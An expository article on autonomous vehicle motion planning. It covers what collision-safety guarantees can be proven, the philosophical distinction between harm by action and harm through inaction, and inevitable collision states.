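# Harm by action and harm through inaction in autonomous vehicle planning: what can be guaranteed

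## How an autonomous vehicle plans, and how the question arose

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that senses its surroundings, plans a path through them and drives without a human driver. Regulations call the system that does the driving an automated driving system (ADS). These vehicles already carry passengers in several American cities, and their crash records are now long enough to compare with those of human drivers. But crash records only describe past driving. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a branch of robotics known as motion safety have studied what an engineer can prove, before the vehicle sets off, about the collisions it will and will not have. That depends on how the vehicle plans and how little of the road it has measured when it does so.

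### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module compares the data with a map to work out where the vehicle is and which way it points. A perception module uses the data to identify objects and estimate their positions and speeds, and a prediction module estimates the path of each object over the next several seconds. The planner then computes a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over time, and the controller converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

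*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning itself into three layers: choosing a path from origin to destination, choosing how to behave along it, and generating a motion that the vehicle can physically carry out. Proofs about collisions concern the third layer, where the plan specifies exactly which part of the road the vehicle will occupy at each moment.

Many developers have since merged the modules into large neural networks that learn the whole task together. One motive, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that a perception module can score well on detection tests and still give the planner little of what it needs. Tesla went furthest in 2024, when it replaced its entire chain of modules with a single network. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its components jointly but keeps explicit objects and road layouts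 inside the system, as its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. It also keeps a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is a safeguard but not a proof of safety. Still, the arrangement suggests why older work on motion safety still applies to the newer software, since a rule about which trajectories are acceptable can be used on a trajectory from any planner.

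No vehicle computes its whole journey in this detail, because the calculation would take too long and most of it would rest on guesses about traffic that has not yet appeared. *Safe Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Petti and Fraichard, 2005) describes the usual solution, which is to plan a short stretch, start driving it, and then replace the plan with a new one. The paper came from INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science, as did much of the early theory. Each round of planning is allowed a fixed time, δ. At time *t* the planner takes in a new world model, which represents the surroundings and their possible futures. It then searches for trajectories that begin where the vehicle will be at *t* + δ, because the vehicle keeps following its old plan in the meantime. When δ runs out, the planner hands over the best safe trajectory it has found, however short,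 and the next round begins. In Petti and Fraichard's implementation for a car-like vehicle, a round lasted one second.

This is a hard deadline. The vehicle cannot safely wait until it has a good plan because, as Petti and Fraichard point out, a vehicle that stands still on a road with moving traffic may be hit. A round must also be no longer than the period for which the predictions stay valid.

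A newer plan replaces each plan before the vehicle has driven most of it. The undriven part still matters because, if the next search fails, the vehicle has only the old plan, and a plan that ends at speed in front of a wall is no use. Benenson and Parent (2008), in *Design of an urban driverless ground vehicle*, dealt with this on a small electric car by requiring every plan to end at a standstill. The car seldom stopped, because a new plan arrived twice a second and postponed the final braking.

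### One street, partly measured

Suppose a car with Benenson and Parent's equipment drives down a residential street at 30 km/h. Its laser scanner reaches 40 metres and refreshes the world model 15 times a second, so the car moves a little over half a metre between measurements and about four metres between plans. A delivery van stands at the kerb ahead. A cyclist is riding in front of the car, in the same direction. A woman stands on the far pavement at the edge of the road, looking at her phone.

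The world model contains the van, the cyclist and the woman. It is incomplete because it contains nothing about the street beyond 40 metres or the strip of road behind the van, from which no laser light has come back. The strip behind the van is an occlusion, an area that an object hides from the sensors. A child may be standing there. Better processing of the same measurements will not reveal whether one is, but a planner can treat the area as unknown instead of empty. Benenson and Parent's software distinguished between occupied, free and unobserved space, and their car slowed down for pedestrians who might step out of the unobserved space.

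Even what the model contains is uncertain, for two reasons. The first is noise. If the estimate of the cyclist's speed is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is wrong by a metre and a half after three seconds, which is about the width of a cycle lane. Better sensors reduce this error. Waymo combines lidar, cameras and radar partly because each works in conditions where the others do poorly, and it adds a detailed map recorded in advance. The second reason is that sensors cannot measure a choice someone has not yet made. The woman with the phone may cross, wait or walk away, and perhaps she has not decided. The map also helps little with the van, because it can show the kerb behind the van but not anyone standing there.

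Every planner has to fill these gaps somehow. It can treat the most likely future as certain, weigh several futures by probability, or allow for every movement that other road users could make within stated limits. The last approach is called a conservative model. The choice of model determines what anyone can later prove.

### What a guarantee is

Here, a guarantee is a proof that a certain harm cannot occur as long as stated assumptions about the vehicle and other road users hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes such guarantees for AI systems in general, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states the required property, and the verifier shows that the system has it relative to the model. On the street above, the model might include the assumptions that no pedestrian moves faster than three metres per second and that the brakes deliver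 a certain deceleration. The specification might be that the moving car never touches a pedestrian. The verifier would then check each plan before the controller received it.

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification provides a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". The guarantee has no exceptions as long as those assumptions hold. But if a teenager sprints out from behind the van at six metres per second, which is outside the assumptions, the proof does not cover the case and the car might not stop in time.

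A low crash rate is a different kind of evidence, because it does not show that any particular kind of crash is impossible. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published a study of Waymo's driverless cars. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same cities, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures, reported in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cover 271 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes. These are strong results, and they should matter more than a theorem to anyone deciding whether to ride in such a car. But Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was responsible, so it does not distinguish between a Waymo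 car hitting someone and someone hitting a Waymo car.

Even a long driving record may be too short to assess the rarest and worst outcomes. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites a calculation that a vehicle would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do. Clubic notes that Waymo, after 271 million miles, had not yet driven enough to report on fatal crashes separately.

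A subtler problem with clean records is that a robot can have one even if its planning method fails basic safety requirements. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007), published before any driverless taxi was in service, examined robots that had guided visitors around museums and an automated wheelchair that had carried people through the crowded central station in Ulm. None had had noticeable problems with collisions. Fraichard then checked whether their planning methods accounted for the robot's own dynamics (a heavy machine cannot stop on the spot), accounted for how other objects will move, and looked ahead without a cut-off after a few seconds. Every method failed at least one of these requirements, and two of the three methods treated a walking person as a stationary obstacle.

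Fraichard conjectured that these robots had avoided collisions because people kept out of their way, and that they could have collided with blind visitors. He did not test this, and presented it as a provocation. Whether or not he was right, the robots' record alone could not show how much the robots and the crowd had each contributed to avoiding collisions. A robotaxi's safety record likewise depends partly on other drivers braking for it. On this reasoning, INRIA's *Motivation and Objectives*, the statement for a 2010 workshop on robot safety, stated that success in a limited set of experiments "is not enough" and that researchers must specify the conditions under which a level of safety holds.

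Road testing is still necessary, because a theorem offers little protection if its assumptions often fail on real streets, and only driving there will show how often they fail.

### What the proofs leave out

Some of those assumptions are large. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, sorts the causes of collisions into hardware failures (such as brake failure), software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors. A vehicle makes a perceptual error when it misperceives its surroundings, and a reasoning error when it perceives them adequately but makes the wrong decision. A later article by Fraichard gives an example of each from 2016. The perceptual error occurred in May, when a car crashed and killed its driver after its camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. The reasoning error occurred in February, when a self-driving vehicle chose wrongly and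 caused a crash, the first for which such a vehicle was at fault.

His analysis covers only reasoning errors. He assumes that the hardware and software work and that the vehicle understands its current situation accurately. Most proofs in this field rest on similar assumptions, and in what follows, "planning error" means a reasoning error made under these conditions.

Such proofs can account for some sensor limits, including occlusion, which is not a perceptual error. If the software marks the strip behind the van as unobserved, the world model is correct as far as it goes, and the planner can slow down for what may be there. But if a child is standing in the strip and the software marks it as free, the model is false, and a proof based on it has a false premise.

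Benenson and Parent acknowledged that their own car relied on imperfect sensing and untested assumptions. The laser scanned in a single horizontal plane, so it missed low obstacles, and the software assumed that the ground was flat. A camera helped distinguish road from non-road, but they expected its classifier to mislabel about one image region in twenty. Engineers can sometimes have the vehicle check an assumption itself. For an earlier controller, the team set a limit on how far the car could stray from its planned trajectory, and exceeding it triggered an emergency stop, but there is no equally simple check for a pedestrian the software has failed to detect.

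### The claim of 2008

*Achievable safety of driverless ground vehicles* (Benenson, Fraichard and Parent, 2008) raised the question in its present form. It considers a vehicle that relies on its own sensors among fixed and moving obstacles, and argues that the usual notion of safety, that no collision ever occurs, does not apply to such a vehicle because others can still drive into it. An engineer can guarantee that the vehicle will not harm by action, as long as it always has a trajectory on which it can stop without hitting anything, but no one can guarantee that it will not harm through inaction, for instance by standing where another vehicle is about to hit it.

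In their account of the electric car, published the same year, Benenson and Parent more cautiously called the second half "still an open problem in the general case". This wording leaves room for partial solutions, which a flat denial would rule out.

The two halves echo Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", which forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The 2008 claim implies that an autonomous vehicle can obey the first clause but cannot be guaranteed to obey the second. The law would be unworkable as a specification for a car anyway. Goodall, who rewrote it for automated vehicles, observes that a literal reading would prohibit sudden braking, because it can cause whiplash, and might keep the car from ever leaving the driveway. He also describes a car that is working perfectly but cannot avoid a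 collision, because it is waiting at a red light, surrounded by other cars, when a distracted truck driver comes up from behind.

In Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", engineers have built a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. The company's robot psychologist explains that such a robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Dropping the weight would not count as an injury, because the robot could still prevent one, and failing to catch it would only be inaction, which the shorter law allows. A car that brakes to a halt just beyond a blind bend is similar, because it hits nothing itself but endangers the traffic behind it.

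Two questions follow from the claim. Which harms can an engineer prove an autonomous vehicle will never cause, and what must be true of the vehicle and everyone around it for the proof to hold? When a vehicle could prevent a crash it did not start, what do its builders and operators owe to those who would be hurt?

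## When a vehicle does harm and when it allows harm

The 2008 claim depends on a distinction between harm a vehicle causes by acting and harm it fails to prevent. With people, we usually check whether they did anything. The nearest equivalent for a machine is to check its command log. The vehicle then counts as having acted if its planner changed the plan just before a crash, and as inactive if the planner kept to the old plan.

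Three crashes show a problem with this test. In the first, the woman with the phone steps off the kerb when the car is 30 metres away, and the planner keeps its present trajectory, so the car hits her at a steady 30 km/h. In the second, the car is standing at a red light, with empty road beside it, when a truck hits it from behind and hurts the passenger. In the third, a child runs out and the car brakes hard and stops in time, but a van following too closely hits it and the van's driver is injured. The car had just changed its plan only in the third crash. Judged by the log, then, it did harm to the van driver but only allowed harm to the woman, which hardly anyone would accept.

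Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about where to draw the line between doing harm and allowing it, mainly because many people believe that doing harm is harder to justify. Their examples often involve trams, jeeps and rolling boulders, so their accounts are fairly easy to apply to road vehicles, though the results are not always sensible.

### Starting a sequence or letting one run

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which divided allowing into two main kinds. A person forbears to prevent a harm when they could stop a sequence of events already under way but do not, like someone who lets a tap go on leaking. A person enables a harm by removing an obstacle that was holding events back, like someone who pulls out a plug. Foot did not equate doing with acting or allowing with omitting. For example, an actor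 who fails to turn up spoils the performance by an omission, but this still counts as doing rather than allowing.

The same paper introduced the runaway tram, whose driver can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. Foot describes the driver as caught between a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one. On this description, a driver who leaves the controls alone injures the five rather than just failing to rescue them.

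Foot's more general version of the idea, in *Killing and Letting Die*, is that a person is the agent of a harm if they originate or sustain the sequence that leads to it. In one of her two stories, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the tide and have to leave behind a man who is in some other danger. In the other, the man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks they may leave the man in the first story but may not drive over him in the second, although one man would die and five would live in both. She counts driving on in the second story as starting a fatal sequence, even though the jeep is already moving, because the man "is in no danger unless from us".

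The woman with the phone is in the same position, since nothing threatens her except the car. The car is also physically active, because it has to keep powering its wheels to hold a steady speed. At the red light, by contrast, the truck's approach is the harmful sequence, and the car forbears to prevent it. The braking car is harder to classify. The van was already approaching from behind, and the gap between them kept its driver safe, so closing the gap looks like enabling, which Foot treats as a kind of allowing. But a driver who brakes hard just to frighten a tailgater closes the gap in the same way, and it would be strange to say he merely allowed the crash.

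The best-known objection to Foot comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. In his example, a man regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man allowed the death, but no deadly sequence seems to have been under way when he left. In her survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard replies that it doesn't matter when the sequence began, only that it is "appropriately independent" of the agent's actions. This cannot mean causally independent, because the agent could have prevented the death. Woollard concedes that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what kind of independence it needs.

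### Counting the available movements

In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett wanted a test that did not rely on the everyday meaning of words like "allow". In his example Push, a vehicle stands unbraked on a slope above a cliff, and a man pushes it so that it rolls over the edge. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man could put a rock in its way but does not. Bennett imagines a space of all the ways the man could move at that moment, including staying still. In Push, only a tiny part of the space leads to the vehicle's destruction, so the man makes it happen. In Stayback, almost all of the space does, so he allows it. The part that leads to destruction and the rest both contain infinitely many movements, so instead of counting them, Bennett compares how specific a description of each part would have to be.

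A planner also works with a space of possible movements, so an engineer might hope to compute the answer. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h in a street too narrow for swerving, and can brake at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, braking rates in about 89% of that range would stop the car in time. At five metres, only about 13% would. If equal parts of the range count equally, a car that drives on makes the collision happen at 40 metres and allows it at five. Bennett assesses Stayback at the last moment when the rock would still have helped. At the corresponding moment for the car, only full braking would save the pedestrian, so running her over counts as allowing the collision.

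Stationary vehicles cause the opposite problem. Critics of Bennett describe cases like that of Henry, who is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he keeps still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, but any movement will prevent this. Most people think that Henry allows the circuit to close. Bennett's test implies that he makes it close, and Bennett accepts this. If a van reverses slowly towards a stationary driverless car in an otherwise empty car park, most of the movements open to the car would take it out of the way, so the test implies that the car would make the collision happen by staying put.

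Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, found that the measure also counts moving at more than half one's top speed as negative, which is odd because that category is meant for not doing things. This happens because, on a flat surface, the combinations of speed and direction below half the maximum speed fill only a quarter of the space of possible movements.

Woollard's survey describes a more general objection from Frances Howard-Snyder. An assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands by to shoot if the first hesitates. Most other things the first assassin could have done would still have left the victim dead, so Bennett's test implies that he merely allowed the death. It is a mistake to assume that a person does harm only if they make the difference to whether it happens. A car that runs someone over has done harm even if the car behind would otherwise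 have hit them a moment later.

### Being part of the sequence

Woollard (2008), in *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, reads Foot as holding that an agent brings about an outcome only if the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. Applying this view requires explaining what makes a fact part of a sequence and not just a condition for it, as oxygen is a condition for a house fire. Woollard offers an explanation in *The New Trolley Problem* and applies it to driverless cars.

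On this account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning that something is present rather than missing, or if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. Woollard's example is Bob, who is driving to hospital with a deadly snakebite. If Bob pushes a boulder out of his way and it rolls down the slope and crushes Victor, he does harm, because every fact in the chain is positive. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob does not park his car in front of it, he merely allows the death, because his only connection with it is a negative fact about something that belongs to him, namely that his car was not there.

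The car moves along the road, reaches the woman with the phone and strikes her, so the chain leading to her injury is positive. At the red light, the chain consists of the truck's movement, and the car is part of it only because it did not move away. That answer might change if the car had stopped for no reason in the fast lane of a motorway, because standing still could itself be a substantial fact where drivers expect traffic to keep moving. In the braking case, the car slows sharply, the gap closes and the van hits it. These are all positive facts, so on this account the car apparently does harm to the van's driver, however good its reason for braking.

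Ownership also affects the classification. In two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a firefighter has set up a net under someone jumping from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to save two other people, he only allows the death. Woollard's survey presents a version without the difference in motive, in which a private citizen needs a net to save his wife, and concludes that it still matters whether he takes his own net or the jumper's.

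This is also where the account is most open to attack. What people take for granted and what belongs to whom are partly matters of convention. On a road, they depend on the traffic rules, as with the question of who is entitled to the gap between a car and the van behind it. Someone who wants to use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to decide what the rules should be may object that the distinction already relies on them.

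Driverless cars raise a further difficulty, because moral constraints against doing harm normally protect people from other agents, not from things like rain or lightning. Woollard discusses the view of Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to agents. She replies that people already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body, so a driver who is too frightened to swerve when the car skids towards a pedestrian does harm without moving. She thinks society may have to settle by convention whose body, if anyone's, a driverless car extends.

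The constraint against doing harm may still apply in the meantime. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard imagines a car taking a badly injured passenger to hospital down a road too narrow to swerve on, with a pedestrian trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger dies. Woollard argues that it must still stop, and that the constraint best explains why.

### Harmed compared with what?

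These accounts explain how an agent can be connected to a harm, but not what a harm is. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This works well enough for the woman in the road, who would have been better off if the car had braked, if it had not been there, or if an average human driver had been at the wheel.

The passenger at the red light is a different case. He would have been better off if the car had pulled aside, but no better off with an average human driver, who would probably not have noticed the truck in time. If the car had not been there at all, he might have been at home or in another car. The baseline problem is that an omission has no obvious alternative to compare it with, so the choice of baseline can decide whether there was any harm.

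On the simple account, something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example where this fails. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him by keeping them. The account also fails when a second cause would have led to the same outcome. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack made him no worse off, yet it surely harmed him.

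Their own definition gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and adds a default utility, *d*, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. Suppose that someone does *x*, the outcome is *o*, and *x′* is something else they could have done. Then *x* harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the utility of *o* is below *d*.
- H2: doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than some better outcome.

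Strict harm has a further condition, H3: doing *x′* would not in fact have led to anything worse than *o*. One of H2 and H3 can hold without the other because of how causation is defined here. To test whether *x* was a cause, one may replace it with *x′* while holding some other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, one removes the heart attack but holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, which was true because he was already dead. He then survives, so the heart attack was a cause.

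Under this default, not giving Robin the golf clubs doesn't harm him, because he had no reason to expect them. The default also explains why failing to tip a waiter may harm him in the United States, where he counts on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They regard this as a strength, because it shows exactly what people disagree about. But it also leaves the baseline problem unsolved, since choosing a default now takes the place of choosing a baseline.

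They contrast their approach with that of Richens, Beard and Thompson, who compare what an agent did with a default action instead of a default utility. Under that definition, anyone who performs the default action does no harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient. If the default action for a car were to obey the traffic rules, the car could never harm anyone while obeying them.

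### The car that hits the fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its standard procedure is to alert the driver, Bob, and give him ten seconds to take over, but it will hit the stationary car in eight seconds. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, he would have been hurt much more severely.

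Bob's outcome has the value 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default is 1. H1 holds because the actual outcome, 0.5, is below the default. For H2, the alternative is that the car does not steer into the fence. We hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car, so in this alternative Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed him.

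H3 concerns what would actually have happened otherwise. If the car had not steered into the fence, it would have hit the stationary car. Bob's outcome would then have been 0, which is worse than 0.5, so the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can admit that its car harmed Bob and argue that steering into the fence was still right.

Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have swerved round the other car if the system had alerted him. This adds a third option to the model, with an outcome of 1. Compared with that option, H3 also holds, so the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is therefore about which options belong in the model. The definition does not settle whether Bob drives as well as he thinks, and a manufacturer cannot prove that no other option existed by limiting its software to two.

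If the default for everyone on the road is to be uninjured, all three crashes at the start of this section involve harm. The woman, the passenger and the van driver each end up worse off than the default, and the car could have spared them. But under this definition an absence of action can count as a cause, so the definition does not separate harm by action from harm through inaction. That distinction still depends on the vehicle's part in the sequence of events.

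### Commands and harms

The steady-speed crash shows that a vehicle can do harm without any new command, but a vehicle can also allow harm by carrying one out. Suppose the car at the red light detects the truck and pulls aside, and the truck carries on into a cyclist waiting in front of the car. The car's manoeuvre is deliberate, but it only takes the car out of the truck's way, and the truck's motion injures the cyclist. Woollard's survey similarly treats ducking out of the path of a missile as a case of allowing that involves an action.

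The car set off, drove down the street and hit the woman, and that is not an omission even if the car only failed to brake in the last second. *Letting Climate Change* calls this type of case letting oneself do harm. In its example, a person puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Philosophers disagree about how to classify the afternoon's silence, but nobody would describe the whole episode as only a failure to warn.

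The van driver's injury raises the opposite question of whether a vehicle wrongs someone just because its new command contributed to harm. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, examine nearly the same crash, in which a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely. Under their principle of autonomy, an agent must not adopt a plan that it is bound to believe is incompatible with another person's ethical plans. Driving on violates this principle because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking does not, since the following car may still avoid a collision, so the driver should brake.

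The conclusion seems right, but the test for braking is very lenient. Kim and colleagues require only that the follower's escape be possible, even if it is improbable. Since only braking passes, they see no need to consider how likely or serious the rear-end crash would be. An engineer deciding how hard to brake with a motorcycle close behind would want to know both.

### Does a planner ever omit anything?

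A more radical objection is that the whole distinction depends on human psychology and has no application to a planner. People fail to act because they do not notice, do not think or freeze. A planner evaluates its options and selects one, round after round. Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. In every round, the planner compares candidate trajectories and selects one.
2. Keeping the present course, or standing still, is one of the candidates.
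3. So when the vehicle keeps its course or stands still, this is a computed choice, just as braking is.
4. An omission is a failure to act and not a chosen action.
5. Therefore a planner has no omissions, and any harm it could have prevented is harm by action.

If this is right, the 2008 claim does not hold, because an engineer can guarantee that a vehicle will not cause harm by action only if some preventable crashes do not count as harm by action.

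The early steps of the argument are well supported. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, observes that people may forgive a human driver for a bad split-second decision, but that the designers of automated cars do not have that excuse. The word "not" in "not braking" doesn't answer the argument either, because the same behaviour can be described without it. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, imagines a sceptic who invents the verb "to ose", meaning not to close, so that a crossing keeper who leaves the gate open has positively osed it. Planning software can likewise give inaction a positive description by listing "keep lane" and "hold position" alongside "brake".

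Step 1 is not quite true, since a planner that runs out of time may simply continue with its old plan, but this is easy to repair because someone designed that fallback too. The more serious fault is in step 4, which assumes that someone who chooses a course of action cannot merely allow the harm that follows. Foot's rescuers knowingly leave one man behind and drive on to save five. They choose to let him die, but they don't kill him. In Woollard's example, someone sees a log rolling towards an enemy and deliberately doesn't stop it. That may be very wrong, but the log's motion does the harm. Conversely, the frightened driver in the skidding car does harm without choosing anything. Whether someone chose their behaviour therefore doesn't determine what part it played in causing the harm.

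The argument is stronger against Quinn's own account, on which an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action. But even on that account, the answer depends on how the behaviour contributes to the harm, which cannot be determined just from the fact that a planner computed the behaviour.

The argument is right that calling something an omission does not excuse it. Foot thinks that leaving a child to drown in a bath can be as bad as pushing the child under, because people owe children care. Bennett doubts that his own version of the distinction has any moral importance. Some defences of the distinction may not carry over to machines. Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* defends it partly on the ground that people have limited minds and cannot take every harmful consequence of their behaviour into account. That defence hardly applies to a planner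 that has already detected the truck and predicted its path, so the planner's builders may have to justify what it allows as well as what it does. The two are still different, and an engineer can prove things about one that do not hold for the other.

### The definitions used from here on

From here on, a vehicle's behaviour harms someone if it causes them an injury they would have avoided if the vehicle had taken another physically possible trajectory. This is roughly the definition of Beckers and colleagues, with being uninjured as the default and the alternatives limited to such trajectories.

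Harm by action is harm that the vehicle causes by its own motion. The central case is driving into someone, whether or not the planner has just changed its plan. Braking so hard that a following vehicle cannot avoid a crash is also harm by action, even when the braking is justified. It needs a separate proof, because proving that a vehicle will never drive into anything does not prove that it leaves enough room behind it.

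Harm through inaction is harm that the vehicle could have prevented, and in which its only role was failing to make a movement that would have helped. Neither this term nor "harm by action" implies fault or a legal duty. Bennett recommends keeping fault and duty out of the distinction, so that excuses such as "I did not know" can apply to both kinds of harm. If the car at the red light never detected the truck but could have pulled aside, it still allowed the crash, and the failure to detect the truck affects only whether anyone is to blame.

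## Why freedom from all collisions cannot be guaranteed

A collision can become unavoidable well before impact. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h towards a wall that blocks a narrow street, and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². It needs a little over 17 metres to stop, so if it is still going that fast 10 metres from the wall, it will crash whatever its planner does. Fraichard and Asama (2004) named this situation in *Inevitable Collision States*. An inevitable collision state is one from which every trajectory the vehicle could follow eventually leads to a collision.

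### The formal definition

Let *s* be the vehicle's present state, meaning its position, speed and whatever else determines how it can move. Let Φ be the set of all trajectories it could physically follow from there, and let φ(*s*, *t*) be the state that trajectory φ brings it to at time *t*. In Fraichard's notation, *s* is an inevitable collision state if and only if

∀φ ∈ Φ, ∃*t*: φ(*s*, *t*) is a collision state.

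In a state that meets this definition, every trajectory eventually leads to a collision. The time of the collision may differ between trajectories, so braking may only delay it. The trajectories are endless, so a clear road for the next ten seconds does not make a state safe. A state does not meet the definition if at least one endless trajectory avoids every collision, given the information the vehicle has.

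When all the obstacles are fixed, standing still is a trajectory of this kind. *The region of inevitable collision*, a passage in Steven LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and is trapped in a dead-end alley, but can stop and stay there without hitting anything. The danger zone in front of a fixed obstacle grows with the square of the speed. For the car above, it is about 4 metres long at 30 km/h and 17 metres at 60 km/h.

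Stopping is not enough when an obstacle is moving. A robot that travels along a line at 2 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop in front of a fixed object. If the object is coming towards it at 1 metre per second and will not stop, the robot has to brake and then back away at the object's speed. Fraichard's formula gives 4.5 metres as the distance the robot needs between itself and the object when it starts braking.

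### The compactor

Fraichard uses a trash compactor to show how much time a vehicle has to decide and how far ahead it must look. One plate is fixed, and the other moves towards it at constant speed. A robot stands between them and can move only left or right, parallel to the plates.

Suppose the moving plate is 10 metres from that line and approaches it at 2 metres per second, so it arrives after *t*c = 5 seconds. The nearest exit is 3 metres to the left and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, so escape takes δe = 3 seconds. The robot must start moving within 2 seconds. If it is still in the middle after that, it is in an inevitable collision state for up to three seconds before the plate hits it.

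With δd for the time the robot takes to decide and δh for how far ahead it predicts, the general bounds are:

- δd < *t*c − δe
- δh ≥ δd + δe

Under the second bound, the robot must predict at least four seconds ahead if deciding takes one second. If it predicts only 3.5 seconds ahead, it detects the collision 1.5 seconds after the start, sets off at 2.5 seconds and would reach the exit at 5.5 seconds, half a second too late.

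Both bounds depend on the situation, so an engineer cannot choose fixed values that work on all roads. A planner that needs one second per round is fast enough if the plate starts at 10 metres. If the plate starts at 7 metres, the robot has only half a second to decide, and at 6 metres it has no time. In a very wide compactor with a very slow plate, the nearest exit might be 100 metres away, and the robot would have to look more than 100 seconds ahead.

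Fraichard then adds another plate, which shows why a planner cannot deal with obstacles one at a time. Suppose the original plate extends 3 metres to the robot's left and 6 metres to its right, and arrives after 5 seconds as before. The added plate covers the next 5 metres on the left and arrives after 7 seconds. The robot could escape the original plate alone by moving left, or the added one alone by standing still. Together they make a collision unavoidable. If the robot moves right, it needs 6 seconds to clear the original plate but has only 5. If it moves left, it clears the original plate in time, but it needs 8 seconds to get past the added one and has only 7. A car faces the same problem when it swerves round a pedestrian into the path of an oncoming van.

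According to *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015), an engineer can guarantee that no collision will ever occur if the robot always decides in time and has a complete model of the future as far ahead as it needs. An engineer can model a compactor plate this way because its speed never changes, but can't know whether a woman standing at the kerb with her phone will step into the road.

### Three ways to predict a pedestrian

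A planner can treat its best guess about what a pedestrian will do as a fact. If it predicts that she will stay on the pavement, it can prove that driving past is safe, but the proof no longer holds once she steps off. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, simulated a four-way intersection without traffic lights, where a planner that ignored the uncertainty in its predictions collided in 36% of the trials.

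A conservative model replaces the guess with her reachable set, which contains every position she could occupy at a given time. If she never exceeds 3 metres per second, this set is a disc with a radius of 3 metres after one second, 15 after five seconds and 180 after a minute. A car that stays outside this growing disc for its whole trajectory is therefore guaranteed not to touch her.

The disc keeps growing, and the definition of an inevitable collision state requires an endless trajectory. Eventually the disc covers the whole street and every place the car could have gone, including anywhere it could have parked. Every trajectory then meets the reachable set at some time, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state. A planner required to avoid such states would have no permissible action.

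Robots have had a milder version of this problem in practice. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's cautious predictions for nearby people, taken together, rule out every movement. More accurate predictions of each person do not solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for one another, and a robot needs a model of that cooperation. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) notes that a car near a hidden area may similarly be unable to move until it has information about the whole area, if its planner must ensure safety with probability one.

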